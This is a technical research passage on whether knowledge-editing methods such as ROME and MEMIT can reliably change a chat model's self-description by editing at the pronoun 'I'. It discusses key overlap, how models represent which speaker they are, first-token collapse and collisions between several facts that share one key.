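The overlap ratio, the share of an edit that another key $k'$ also receives, shows how far an edit to "I" would reach. In compact form it is

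$$r(k') = \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k'}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

An ideal edit to "I" would have $r$ close to 1 whenever the assistant is speaking and close to 0 for everyone else.

Suppose that keys have three components and $C$ is the identity matrix. The first component is the same for all uses of "I", and the other two vary with the context. The model's own "I" has the key (0.8, 0.6, 0) in one conversation and (0.8, 0, 0.6) in another, while another speaker's "I" has (0.8, −0.6, 0). Averaging over many random prefixes cancels the second and third components, which leaves the key (0.8, 0, 0). The dot product of this averaged key with each of the three keys is 0.64, the same as its dot product with itself, so $r$ is 1 in every case.

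If the editor uses the key from the first conversation instead, the other speaker's ratio is $0.64 - 0.36 = 0.28$. But the ratio in the model's second conversation is only 0.64, so the edit is weaker where it should apply. Averaging the two own-turn keys gives (0.8, 0.3, 0.3), which fixes that but applies more of the change to the other speaker.

| Key used for the edit | Own turn, first conversation | Own turn, second conversation | Another speaker |
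|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged over random prefixes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First own turn only | 1 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Mean of both own turns | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |

These numbers are invented, and real keys have thousands of components. The example does show what to look for, though. Suppose every key for "I" consists of a shared part of length $w$ and, at right angles to it, a speaker part of length $s$, and suppose the editor averages over the model's own turns only. If another speaker's part points in the opposite direction, that speaker receives

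$$r = \frac{w^2-s^2}{w^2+s^2}$$

To keep this below 10%, $s$ must be at least about 90% as long as $w$. If the two speaker parts are merely unrelated, the numerator is $w^2$, and $s$ must be at least three times as long as $w$. With random prefixes, the speaker parts cancel however large they are, and $r$ is 1. The standard procedure would therefore spread the edit to every speaker, even in a model that distinguished speakers perfectly at this layer.

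The result also depends on the matrix $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia, where first-person text is uncommon and chat templates are presumably almost absent. If the directions that distinguish speakers in a chat vary little in that sample, $C^{-1}$ will give them extra weight. In the example, multiplying the second component's weight by four changes the other speaker's ratio for the first own-turn key from 0.28 to −0.38, so the edit would push that speaker's output the opposite way. But the same change lowers the ratio in the model's second conversation from 0.64 to 0.31. The averaged key still gives 1 throughout. Anyone editing a chat model would do better to estimate $C$ from chat text.

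How much overlap is too much? Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, derived bounds for this, on the simplifying assumption that the edited layer reaches the output through a single attention layer. They use the numerator of the overlap ratio, $\beta = k'^T C^{-1} k_*$, which they call whitened similarity. Leaving out the factors that depend on the model's other weights, the bounds are

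$$\beta_{\min} \propto \frac{\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2}{\lVert v_*\rVert}, \qquad \beta_{\max} \propto \frac{\epsilon_3}{\lVert v_*\rVert}$$

Keys that should receive the edit need a similarity above $\beta_{\min}$, and all others need one below $\beta_{\max}$. Measured in logits, $\epsilon_1$ is the old answer's lead over the new one before the edit, $\epsilon_2$ is the lead the new answer should have afterwards, and $\epsilon_3$ is the correct answer's lead in a case the edit should not change.

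A larger value vector lowers both bounds. The editor can use a larger value to make a weak match succeed, but unrelated keys will then trigger the new answer more easily too. This would matter a lot for "I". When a character in a story begins "I was made by", the model often has no strongly preferred continuation, so $\epsilon_3$ is small and even a modest overlap could make it complete the sentence with X.

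The practical harm from a leak depends on the relation. Few human speakers say "I was made by", so a leak there might surface mainly in fiction about robots or in conversations about other AI systems. People often say "I work for" and "I live in", so a leak there could surface much more widely. The usual specificity test would miss both leaks because it checks other subjects with other names. A suitable test would attribute the same words to a different speaker and check that the edit has not changed the answer.

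### Answers without an "I"

Even an edit with a perfect key for the model's own "I" can take effect only where that word occurs. The question "Who made you?" does not contain it. If the model replies "I was made by X", the edit can take effect at the first word, in time to influence the company's name. If the model replies with the name alone, "I" never occurs, and the model will give its old answer unless something else in the conversation has a similar key.

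An edit might therefore make a model name one company in a full sentence and another in a one-word reply. This is also an inference, but it would be easy to check. Good first tests of any edit made at "I" would be to ask for a one-word answer and to ask a yes-or-no question about the old developer.

Moving the edit from "I" to "you" handles questions like "Who made you?", but "you" doesn't always refer to the model either. It refers to a colleague when the user pastes in an email to that colleague for correction, and to the user when the model says it. Some questions about the model, such as "Which company trained this assistant?", contain neither pronoun.

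Other forms of the first person have their own keys. "My developer is" begins with a different token, and in "X trained me" the pronoun comes after the name, so it cannot affect the name. The nearest measured case is rephrasing a name. Yan and colleagues edited facts in LLaMA-2 with ROME, and when they then rephrased the subject, for example from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", the success rate fell from 100% to 61%. "I", "me" and "my" might do better or worse than that, since they are very common words and the model has had ample opportunity to learn how they relate to each other.

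An edit could also target the last token of the question instead of a pronoun. But questions about the model's origin come in many wordings, and when Deng and colleagues used ROME to edit at that position, it did worst on rewordings.

### Could the model have resolved "I" already?

A serious objection is that the key depends on the context as well as the word. ROME edits GPT-2 XL at layer 18, and attention in the many layers before it could have carried information from earlier tokens to "I". Those layers could combine the marker of the assistant's turn with "I", much as they seem to combine "Space" with "Needle", so that the edited layer receives something closer to "I, the assistant".

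This may well happen. The standard procedure would still fail, because it averages over speakers and so discards the difference between them. But an edit with own-turn prefixes could work if the part of the key that depends on the speaker is large and stable enough. One would have to measure the keys to find out.

A difference between the keys for "I" in the user's turn and the assistant's would not be enough to show that "I" fails as a fixed subject, because keys for ordinary names also shift with context. Yan and colleagues measured this shift on 100 facts in LLaMA-2, scoring each key's similarity to the subject's original key, which scores 1. When they put 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text before the prompt, the similarity dropped to between 0.2 and 0.9, even though the subject was unchanged. Rephrasing the subject or shuffling its tokens generally brought it below 0.4.

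Different entities can also have similar keys. Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for keys similar to those of their subjects. The best match for Michael Jordan was the word "Kobe" in a passage about career assists, and the best match for the BMW Z3 was the Toyota Celica in a report on a rally. Words seem to have similar keys when they tend to occur in similar text, even if they refer to different things. If so, the key for the assistant's "I" might be closer to the key for a polite customer-service agent's "I" in a story than to the key for the assistant's own "I" in a poem. This is a guess, but measuring the keys should rule it out if it is wrong.

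The most informative design would vary the speaker and the context separately. The first test would place a sentence beginning "I was made by" in the assistant's turn and in the user's turn, with the same text before it, and record the key at "I" in the layer to be edited. The second would keep the speaker fixed and change the conversation's topic, length and language, and the question just asked. The objection succeeds if the overlap ratio stays high among the assistant's own uses of "I" and is clearly lower for every other speaker, with no overlap between the two ranges. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) reports a favourable case in GPT-J, where the keys for two facts about the same named subject had a cosine similarity near 1.

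Quotation needs a separate check. When the assistant writes a story in which a clockwork soldier says "I was made by an old man in Prague", the "I" appears in the assistant's turn but refers to the soldier. A key that reflects only the turn marker would treat that "I" as the assistant's. Kaplan's rule depends on who is speaking on that occasion, which the chat template does not identify in fiction, role-play or reported speech.

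Even a clear gap between the two ranges would not be enough to predict how an edit behaves. In Yan and colleagues' tests, ROME still succeeded 89.8% of the time after the long, unrelated context, and 61% of the time with rephrased subjects, even though the similarities for those were mostly below 0.4. The similarities and the success rates come from different samples of facts, so they don't establish a threshold, but partial overlap is evidently often enough for an edit to take effect. In the worked example, this should help the edit work in the model's second conversation, where the ratio is 0.64, but the other speaker's ratio of 0.28 may not be low enough to prevent the edit from affecting them too.

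Current work on making edits robust does not solve this, because it aims at the opposite result, an edit that holds across different wordings and contexts. Yan and colleagues added a small trained module, REP, that moves the keys of a subject's variants towards one common key. With ROME, it raised success on rephrased subjects from 61% to 88% for variants seen in training and from 63% to 76% for new ones, while the share of related facts left intact fell slightly, from 96.1% to 94.6%. Park and colleagues found that a preceding sentence related to the old answer can undo an edit. For example, after an edit that changes Tim Cook's employer to Amazon, a question about the iPhone can bring back "Apple". Sentences chosen for this purpose cut MEMIT's success rate from about 91% to 69%. Their method, CoRE, therefore penalises differences between the model's internal vectors across contexts while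 it searches for the new value.

Both methods make the edit depend less on context, which is right for Tim Cook. For "I", the edit should not depend on the topic of the conversation, but it must still depend on who is speaking. REP could perhaps learn this if its training pulled together only the keys from the assistant's turns. But its gate uses each token's key to determine whether to apply the correction, so REP too would need the speaker to be identifiable from the key.

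Another risk of training the fact in with its full context is that the model may come to depend on that context. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) examined edits that train a model to predict a passage word by word. The edited model recalled the facts poorly when the preceding text was missing and almost fully when it was restored. It would be useful for recall of a first-person fact to depend on the assistant's marker, but not on the particular conversation used for the edit.

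Some evidence suggests that a model's internal representations depend on who is speaking. Park and colleagues found that the same distracting sentence interfered more with an edit when it was in the user's turn than in the model's own. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 of 25 models represent their own messages distinctly, in one case at all 64 layers. Those measurements concern the residual stream across a whole message, not the key at "I". The MLP's first matrix and non-linear function, which produce the key from the residual stream, can enlarge or shrink a difference between speakers, so the size of the difference in the keys is still unknown.

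## How models encode which speaker they are

An edit at "I" can apply to the assistant alone only if information about the speaker reaches the position of the edit. The most obvious source is the chat template's markers. Two studies from 2026 help locate this information. One compares a model's internal vectors for the same message in different roles, and the other tracks when, during training, a model begins to write about itself as an AI.

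### The same message in three roles

Li and colleagues placed each of 150 short texts in three conversations, as a message from the assistant in one, the user in another and the system in the third. The wording was identical, so any difference in the model's vectors had to come from the template. The texts were neutral descriptions of 49 to 65 tokens (one describes the entries on a ledger page) and contained no "I" or "you". The researchers wrote the texts, so the experiment measures the role the conversation assigns to a text, not who composed it.

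To see whether the assistant's version stood apart, they compared distances between the vectors at each layer:

$$R_A=\frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU}+D_{AS})/2}$$

Here $D_{US}$ is the distance between the user and system versions of a text, and $D_{AU}$ and $D_{AS}$ are the distances from the assistant version to the user and system versions. If the user and system versions are 4 units apart and the assistant version is 10 units from both, $R_A$ is 0.4, while the same ratio for the user version is about 1.4. A layer carries the mark if $R_A$ is the smallest of the three ratios in at least 80% of the test texts, measured either over the message itself or at the last token of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. Li and colleagues say that a model has a self-index if at least one layer beyond the first third of its depth carries the mark.

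Thirteen of 25 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) had such a mark. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the assistant version stood apart at all 64 layers in each of the 75 test texts. The difference arises in the first layer. Before that layer, the vectors for "assistant", "user" and "system" are almost equally far apart, with a ratio of 0.98. After it, the ratio on the message text is 0.26. From the first third of the text to the last, the gap between the assistant version and the others kept 99% of its size, while the gap between the user and system versions shrank by half.

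The location of the mark varies by model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B had no mark on the message text at any layer, but had one at the start of the answer in all 80 layers. Gemma-4-31B had no mark when the message opened the conversation, but had one at the start of the answer in 40 of 60 layers when the message followed a user's request.

A model without a self-index may still represent the roles differently, and an editing key could reflect that difference. In the twelve models that failed the criterion, the assistant version differed from the other two no more than those two differed from each other, which does not rule out some difference among all three.

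Li and colleagues also asked each model who had written the message, with "you", "the user" and "the system" as the options. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for messages in the assistant's role and at most 0.07 for the others. Seven models recognised their own messages in this sense, five of them only after written reasoning, and all seven had a self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, the probability of that would be

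$$\binom{13}{7}\Big/\binom{25}{7}\approx 0.004$$

The calculation treats the models as independent, but several belong to the same family, so the true figure is probably less impressive. The threshold for recognition is also low. A model only has to answer "you" 10 percentage points more often for its own messages than for the system's, and EXAONE-4.0.1-32B passed with 17% and 5%. Six models had the mark but did not recognise their own messages, so the mark alone is not enough for recognition.

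### Swapping the mark between roles

To find out whether models use the mark, Li and colleagues changed it while the model was running. On texts set aside for this purpose, they found the eight directions at each layer along which the assistant and user versions differed most. They then ran a message in both roles and replaced those eight components of one version with the components from the other:

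$$x' = x + BB^{T}(y-x)$$

The vector $x$ comes from the run they are editing, $y$ comes from the same layer and position in the other run, and the columns of $B$ are the eight directions. If the only direction were the first axis, $x = (5, 3)$ and $y = (1, 2)$ would give $(1, 3)$, with the first component taken from $y$ and the second kept from $x$. They made this swap at every layer, over the message, the template tokens after it and the question that followed.

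"Removal" gives an assistant message the user's components, and "installation" gives a user message the assistant's components. The table shows how often each model answered "you" before the edit, and how much of the gap between the two rates each edit closed. A figure above 100% means the edit overshot.

| Model and mode | "You" for own message | "You" for user's message | Gap closed by removal | Gap closed by installation |
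|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 80% | 4% | 100% | 65% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 97% | 0% | 99% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% | 0% | 99% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99% | 0% | 97% | 52% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 41% | 9% | 130% | 126% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 24% | 5% | 90% | 103% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38% | 0% | 100% | 9% |

Removal cut the rate of "you" to 7% or less in all seven configurations. Swapping eight random directions changed that rate by at most 15 points. The models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two numbers at least 93% of the time, so the edit had not simply damaged them.

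Eight directions don't always hold everything a model uses to track who is speaking. In a number-guessing game, a message announced that its writer had chosen the secret number, and the model had to act on this without being asked who wrote the message. Under one version of the rules, removing the directions stopped gpt-oss-120b from playing the chooser, in every game. Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning still played the chooser every time, although the same edit had changed its answer when it was asked directly who wrote the message.

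Li and colleagues then limited the swap to certain positions or to bands of eight layers in Qwen3.8-27B and the two gpt-oss models. The swap had the most effect at the template tokens that close the message, and before the last third of the layers. The mark is still present in the later layers, but changing it there makes little difference to the answer.

Small details of the template also matter. Qwen3.8-27B's template puts an empty reasoning block before earlier assistant messages. Without that block and with reasoning off, the mark on the message text remained at only 9 of the 64 layers, and the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10. With reasoning on, the mark remained at 51 layers and the model identified 63% of its messages as its own.

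Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B have the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but no self-index, and Li and colleagues conjecture that the self-index forms in training that rewards distinguishing a model's own records from everything else. But the older models' templates add no reasoning block, so formatting may account for part of the difference. It can't account for all of it, since phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B have the self-index without any extra formatting.

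The swap is of limited use for editing a model's self-knowledge. It replaces activations, the vectors computed during one run, with values from a second run of the same message. The weights stay the same, so nothing carries over to the next conversation. The swap also changes which writer the model identifies, not its descriptions of its developer. Because the texts contained no pronouns, the study did not measure the vector at "I".

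### How the assistant's "I" enters in training

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) tracked self-description over the course of training, using models whose developers had published intermediate versions. Pythia-410M's training text was collected before chatbot transcripts were common, while OLMo 2 1B's includes some. Šekrst asked each version ten questions, such as "Are you conscious?", in each of five framings, including a plain question, a story about a chatbot, and a prompt that first tells the model it has no inner life. Each combination was run 25 times, giving 1,250 continuations per version.

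The speaker called itself an AI in only 62 of 42,500 continuations from 34 versions of Pythia-410M. Šekrst read all 62 and judged them accidental. The model usually continued as a human, such as someone discussing meditation or answering a reporter. The OLMo 2 base model produced 765 such self-descriptions over its training, but 74% were in the story framing. It could write lines for a chatbot character but rarely answered a plain question as one.

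Šekrst measured the change with a ratio:

$$\rho=\frac{\text{continuations that contain a first-person AI self-description}}{\text{continuations that mention an AI in the third person}}$$

For Pythia-410M it was 0.008. For OLMo 2 it was 0.058 at the end of the main pretraining run. The first post-training stage, fine-tuning on example dialogues, raised it to 2.34. By the end of post-training it was 1.95, more than thirty times the pretraining value.

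The training text may explain this. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in the pretraining corpus that Šekrst counted, which closely resembles the one OLMo 2 was trained on, and 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues. The dialogues total only about 0.65 billion tokens, compared with four trillion in pretraining, but the phrase appears there in the assistant's turns.

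### Without the chat template

If post-training had attached these self-descriptions to the word "I", they should appear in any text that calls for a first-person answer. Šekrst tested this by giving the post-trained OLMo 2 the same prompts without the template.

| OLMo 2 1B | Base model, raw text | Post-trained, raw text | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker describes itself as an AI | 1.8% | 5.2% | 33.8% |
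| First-person to third-person ratio | 0.058 | 0.17 | 1.95 |
| Answers yes to the plain questions | 30.0% | 32.4% | 8.0% |
| Denies after being told it has no inner life | 53.6% | 48.8% | 92.0% |

The last two columns come from the same weights. Without the template, the post-trained model answered much like the base model, so most of the trained self-description depends on the template's tokens, which users never see. But raw text is unfamiliar input for a chat model, so Šekrst treats the test as a bound on the template's contribution.

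A prompt's wording can apparently do some of what the template does. Šekrst also measured the probabilities of six candidate words after "As an AI language model, I don't have", always as raw text. The share of "feelings" rose from 0.0013 in the base model to 0.21 in the finished one. The sentence identifies the speaker just before the pronoun, which may be why the effect of post-training appears without a template.

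The template also doesn't fully determine who "I" refers to. With the template in place, the model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers, but when the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines, it said it was conscious in 19 of 25. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human's day in 24 of 25 cases, with walks by the river and birdsong. An edit tied to the assistant's turn would presumably also affect the "I" in those diary entries.

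These models have between 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than current assistants, and Šekrst makes no claim about larger ones. The labels come from fixed word patterns applied to the first 300 characters of each continuation, so they can miss what comes later.

In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) found an effect in the same direction in eight chat models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. With the template, 53% of answers to prompts about the model itself contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI", compared with 36% without it. Talk of feelings or experiences rose from 1% to 15% when the template was missing. The corresponding base models gave disclaimers in 12% of cases, so much of the trained behaviour remained without the template. Maczan's prompts and scoring differ from Šekrst's, so it is hard to say whether the larger models depend less on the template.

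The template's influence on how a model speaks may also be separate from the self-index. Li and colleagues found no self-index in the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2, yet the template strongly affects how the 1B version describes itself. This is only weak evidence, because the model sizes differ. But a model could start a reply in the assistant's voice without marking earlier messages as its own, since these are different tasks.

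### Could one position be enough?

On this evidence, the speaker's identity comes largely from template tokens and affects vectors at many positions, and at every layer in models such as Qwen3.8-27B. No single subject token is known to encode it the way "Needle" seems to encode the tower's identity.

That need not rule out an edit at one position. The information can exist in many places as long as the key at the edited position contains enough of it, and some signals about the self do seem to come together. In three of the models, Maczan found a direction at one middle layer that controls disclaimers. Adding it at every generated token, with no template, raised the disclaimer rate to about the level that the template produces or above it:

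| Model | No template | No template, direction added | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 50% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 75% | 75% |

A random direction of the same length had little effect in Llama and Gemma but lowered Qwen's rate by 25 points, so the Qwen result is harder to interpret. Intervening at one layer was enough in each case, but the intervention covered every token of the answer. A direction for disclaimers may also differ from one for the speaker's identity and from the one that separates the assistant from other characters.

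*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) gives better evidence about position. The researchers showed the model a text and asked whether the model had written it. Its accuracy was between 52% and 66% on four sets of texts, while the base model was at chance. They then isolated a vector that distinguished the model's correct "mine" judgements from its correct "not mine" judgements. In the early layers, the vector's activity was spread over the tokens of the text, but around layer 16 it peaked at the tag that announces the assistant's reply and at the last token before the answer. Its strength at that last token also came to track whether the model claimed authorship, but only when the prompt included role tags. Removing the vector at layer 16 cut claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%.

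A spread-out signal can converge, at least in this one model, into a judgement about authorship that draws on style as well as role tags. The texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, and those at the other extreme were unpleasant or technical. An edit that relied on such a signal might treat a friendly passage by someone else as the assistant's own.

None of these positions is the pronoun, either. The closing tokens that matter in Li and colleagues' experiment come after the message, so they don't exist yet when the model is writing "I was made by". Attention only carries information forward, so these tokens can't help the model choose its developer's name in the current message, though they can help it attribute an earlier one.

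The assistant tag comes before every reply, and attention could copy the speaker's identity from the tag to "I". An edit at "I" might then work with keys taken from the assistant's own turns. An editor could also target the tag instead of the pronoun. If the tag's key hardly varies with the question, that edit will affect replies about every topic. If the key varies a lot, the edit may miss rewordings, as ROME did when Deng and colleagues applied it at the end of the question. This is an inference, since none of these studies edited weights at the tag.

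To test whether the signal reaches the pronoun, one could compare the keys at "I" in the assistant's and the user's turns, with and without Li and colleagues' swap. If the two keys differ and the swap brings one close to the other, the signal that models use to attribute messages is also available at "I", where the edit would have to use it.

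## What happens when the subject is one short token with many facts

Even if the assistant's "I" had its own key, two problems would remain. "I" is a single token that often opens a sentence, and a developer may want to attach several facts to it, such as the model's name, maker and limits. Researchers have measured how both conditions affect ROME and MEMIT, but only with named entities. Applying the results to "I" is therefore an inference, though both failures come from how the update is calculated and don't depend on what the names mean.

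### A single token at the start of the prompt

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, used ROME to make each of the about 22,000 CounterFact edits separately on an unedited model. After each edit they measured the model's perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text. A model that always split its probability evenly among 50 tokens, including the correct one, would score 50. The researchers counted a score above 1,000 as a collapse, which 77 of the edits caused in GPT-2 XL and 85 caused in GPT-J.

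Most of the subjects in these cases were single common words at the start of the prompt, as in "Canada is a part of the" or "Arthur is located in". The damage went far beyond the edited fact. The worst-affected GPT-2 XL model scored 0% on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, down from 44.6% before editing.

In a follow-up, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause. The worst edit in their main comparison raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from about 69 to more than 26,000, and another of their tables gives a maximum near 180,000. They found that ROME's published code doesn't quite follow its published formula, as did Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, working independently. The formula uses the averaged key $k_*$ throughout. In two places, the code instead uses $k_0$, the key computed from the prompt with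 no prefix:

$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v_* - Wk_0)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_0}$$

For most subjects the two keys are similar, so the swap makes little difference, but in the collapse cases they are very different. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 in these cases, compared with 9.60 for ordinary edits, while the numerator was only about twice its normal size. Dividing by 0.04 instead of 9.60 makes the weight change 240 times larger.

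The overlap ratio helps explain why this ruins the whole model. The code scales the update so that it produces exactly the wanted change at $k_0$. If $k_0$ has almost no overlap with $k_*$, the update must be enormous to do this, and every key that resembles $k_*$ then receives a change many times larger than intended.

The two keys differ so much because of the token's position. In GPT-type models, the first token of a text can attend only to itself, and in GPT-2 XL the vectors at that position become very similar whatever the word is. At the edited layer, the keys of first tokens were on average 0.578 from their common centre, compared with 13.895 for later tokens. Adding any text before the subject moves its key out of this cluster, so the averaged key lies outside the cluster while the unprefixed key lies inside. Yang and colleagues could not fully explain the clustering. Changing the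 first token's position signal reduced the damage in GPT-2 XL but not in GPT-J.

The raw prompt "I was made by" has the same form as "Canada is a part of the", so editing it in GPT-2 XL or GPT-J with the original code would risk the same collapse.

### Repairing the mismatch

In GPT-2 XL, using the averaged key everywhere, as the formula specifies, prevented the collapse but made most edits fail. The highest perplexity in the collapse cases was about 71, close to the unedited model's, but only 4 of the 77 edits worked (5.19% efficacy). The test prompts still began with the subject, so they produced the unprefixed key, while the edit had stored the new value under the averaged one.

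Yang and colleagues then put one of the random prefixes in front of the test prompts too. Efficacy rose to 100%, but generalisation to paraphrases reached only 16.88%. Other CounterFact edits scored 41.88% on the same measure, so part of the shortfall is specific to these subjects. This fix also requires users to add a prefix whenever a prompt would otherwise begin with such a subject.

Gupta and colleagues also tested the opposite repair, using the unprefixed key throughout. On 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, both repairs kept efficacy above 99%, although averaged keys generalised slightly better to paraphrases (99.1% against 97.0%). The unprefixed key looks less promising for "I" in first position, because if all first tokens have nearly the same key, an edit at that key could affect sentences that begin with almost any word. The weighting by $C^{-1}$ might separate these keys, but nobody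 seems to have checked this for pronouns.

The original code may also account for some of ROME's poor record on long sequences of edits. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, efficacy was 62.4% with that code and 97.9% with a version that used averaged keys throughout.

First-token collapse is mainly a problem for raw prompts in models that add no start token. In a chat model's input, "I" is almost never the first token, because the template's role markers come before it, usually along with a system message and the user's question. Many models also add a special token at the start of any text. The edits that broke GPT-2 XL and GPT-J did not break Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b or Llama3-8b, which add this token, until Yang and colleagues removed it.

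Even with a start token, 21 edits made Llama2-7b collapse. Their subjects ended in a full stop, as in "Call Cobbs, Jr.", and the reason is unknown. The 5% efficacy also suggests a problem that a chat template doesn't remove. An edit can be exact at its own key and still fail if the model uses a different key when it runs. An edit to "I" could fail this way if the editor computes the key from ordinary text but the model produces "I" after an assistant marker.

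### Several facts at one key

A chat template does not prevent key collision, in which edits with the same key need different values. When the preceding text is the same, "I am called", "I was made by" and "I cannot" all have identical keys at "I".

MEMIT's formula shows what happens next. Suppose a batch contains $n$ edits that share one key $k$ of length 1, and let $r_i$ be the change in output that edit $i$ needs. For simplicity, let $C_0 = cI$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $c$ sets the weight on old facts. Every column of $K_1$ is then $k$, which gives

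$$RK_1^{T} = \Big(\sum_i r_i\Big)k^{T}, \qquad C_0 + K_1K_1^{T} = cI + n\,kk^{T}$$

Multiplying $k$ by the second matrix gives $(c+n)k$, so its inverse turns $k$ into $k/(c+n)$. The change in output at the shared key is therefore

$$\Delta k = \frac{1}{c+n}\sum_i r_i$$

When $n$ facts share a key, each edit contributes only $1/(c+n)$ of the change it needs. With $c = 1$ and three facts (name, developer and limits), each edit contributes a quarter. A single fact would get half, as would each of three facts with orthogonal keys. With 100 facts at one key, the share is below 1%. The formula holds for any $C_0$ and any key length, with $c = 1/(k^{T}C_0^{-1}k)$.

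The output at "I" also contains the other facts' changes. If the three changes are equally long and at right angles to each other, the output contains 0.25 of the change required for the fact about the developer, plus an unwanted contribution from the other two that is 0.35 times as long as one full change. Setting $c$ to zero, which gives old facts no weight, raises each share only to a third. MEMIT's later layers can make up some of the shortfall, but no layer can return three different vectors for one key.

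Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *EAMET*, derived a more general version of this result and plotted the weights for real subjects. As they added edits about one subject, the weight of each edit's own change fell and the weights of the other edits about that subject rose. Edits about other subjects had almost no weight. Their method steers the search for values so that facts with similar keys need similar changes, reducing conflict between them. In a batch of 10,000 edits, its success rate stayed stable as the number of facts per subject grew, while the success rates of other methods fell.

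#### How much success drops

Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) measured the effect directly in *MEMIT-Merge*. They took 100 Wikidata facts about people, each with a different relation, and made two datasets that differed only in their subjects. One used a different name for each fact, and the other used "John Smith" for all 100. MEMIT's success rate dropped sharply with just two facts about John Smith in a batch, and was below 50% with ten.

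Their remedy, MEMIT-Merge, searches for a single value that makes the model give all the new answers for a subject, each after its own prompt:

$$v = \arg\min_v \sum_{j} -\log P_v(o_j \mid s, r_j)$$

Here $P_v$ is the model's probability when the edited layer returns $v$ at the subject. All the edits for one subject now share the same change $r$. If the batch still lists that change once per fact, the shared key receives $n/(c+n)$ of it, or three quarters in the example with three facts. The search is now the difficult step, because it has to find one vector that produces every answer.

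These are the success rates for 100 edits:

| Model | MEMIT, distinct subjects | MEMIT, one subject | MEMIT-Merge, one subject | Fine-tuning, one subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| GPT-J | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.28 |

According to the paper's abstract, MEMIT-Merge has a success rate above 90%, which none of these models reached. That rate is for batch sizes at which plain MEMIT has fallen to about 50%, and these must be much smaller than 100. An assistant's name, developer and a few limits would also make a small batch, so the abstract's figure may be the better guide. But it comes from tests on one name, and success on paraphrases was lower throughout, at 0.43 for merged edits on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

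Fine-tuning did about as well with one subject as with many, which supports key collision as the cause. But on GPT-J and Llama-3, where it performed nearly as well as MEMIT-Merge, it preserved only about a quarter of unrelated facts.

#### Keys that include the relation

Facts about one subject can have different keys if the prompt states the relation before the subject. Dong and colleagues compared "John Smith's father is" with "The name of the father of John Smith is". In the second wording, attention can carry the relation to the name. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, this raised the average distance between the keys for different facts about the same person from 0 to 10.5, compared with about 26 for different people. Editing was more successful when the keys were further apart.

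This could help with "I" in a chat, because the user's question comes before the reply. The assistant's "I" may have somewhat different keys after "Who made you?" than after "What is your name?", so the two edits would interfere with each other less. But, as with an edit at the assistant tag, each edit might fail when the question is reworded. This is also an inference from the mechanism.

### When the prompt is a question

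Merged edits are also fragile, which matters for chat models. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, found that a model could often complete the sentence used for the edit but not answer a question about the same fact. To find out why, they added random noise to the edited value in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured how much the value tolerated before the new answer became unreliable. The limit was a noise length of 92.9 on average with one fact per subject, but 23.3 when several facts shared one merged value. The facts pulled the value in almost unrelated directions during the search, so few vectors satisfied them all.

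Turning the statement into a question or an instruction shifted the edited layer's output by 26.1 on average, slightly more than the merged value could tolerate. Merged edits still succeeded on 75.5% of instruction-style prompts, so Liu and colleagues go too far in calling the resulting failure deterministic. Random noise may also have a different effect from a change in wording.

The RoSE method searches for the value using several phrasings of each fact. It also replaces $C$ with the identity matrix, which is the case $c = 1$ in the derivation above. The extra weight that $C^{-1}$ gives to rarely varying directions also magnifies the small differences between a statement's key and a question's. Without this extra weight, the average shift fell to 17.4.

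They tested the methods on S2RKE, a benchmark with about five facts per subject. These are the results for prompts worded as questions or instructions, in per cent:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 26.0 | 22.4 |
| MEMIT | 50.5 | 35.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 63.8 | 34.3 |
| MEMIT-Merge | 75.5 | 75.1 |
| RoSE | 86.7 | 87.3 |

A short self-description might realistically contain five facts, so these results are fairly encouraging for a named subject. Dropping $C$ seems riskier for "I". In these tests, dropping it did little harm to other facts because the keys for different subjects were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.04 in one comparison. The keys for different speakers' "I" may be much more similar, and if $C^{-1}$ helps separate them, removing it would let an edit for one speaker affect others.

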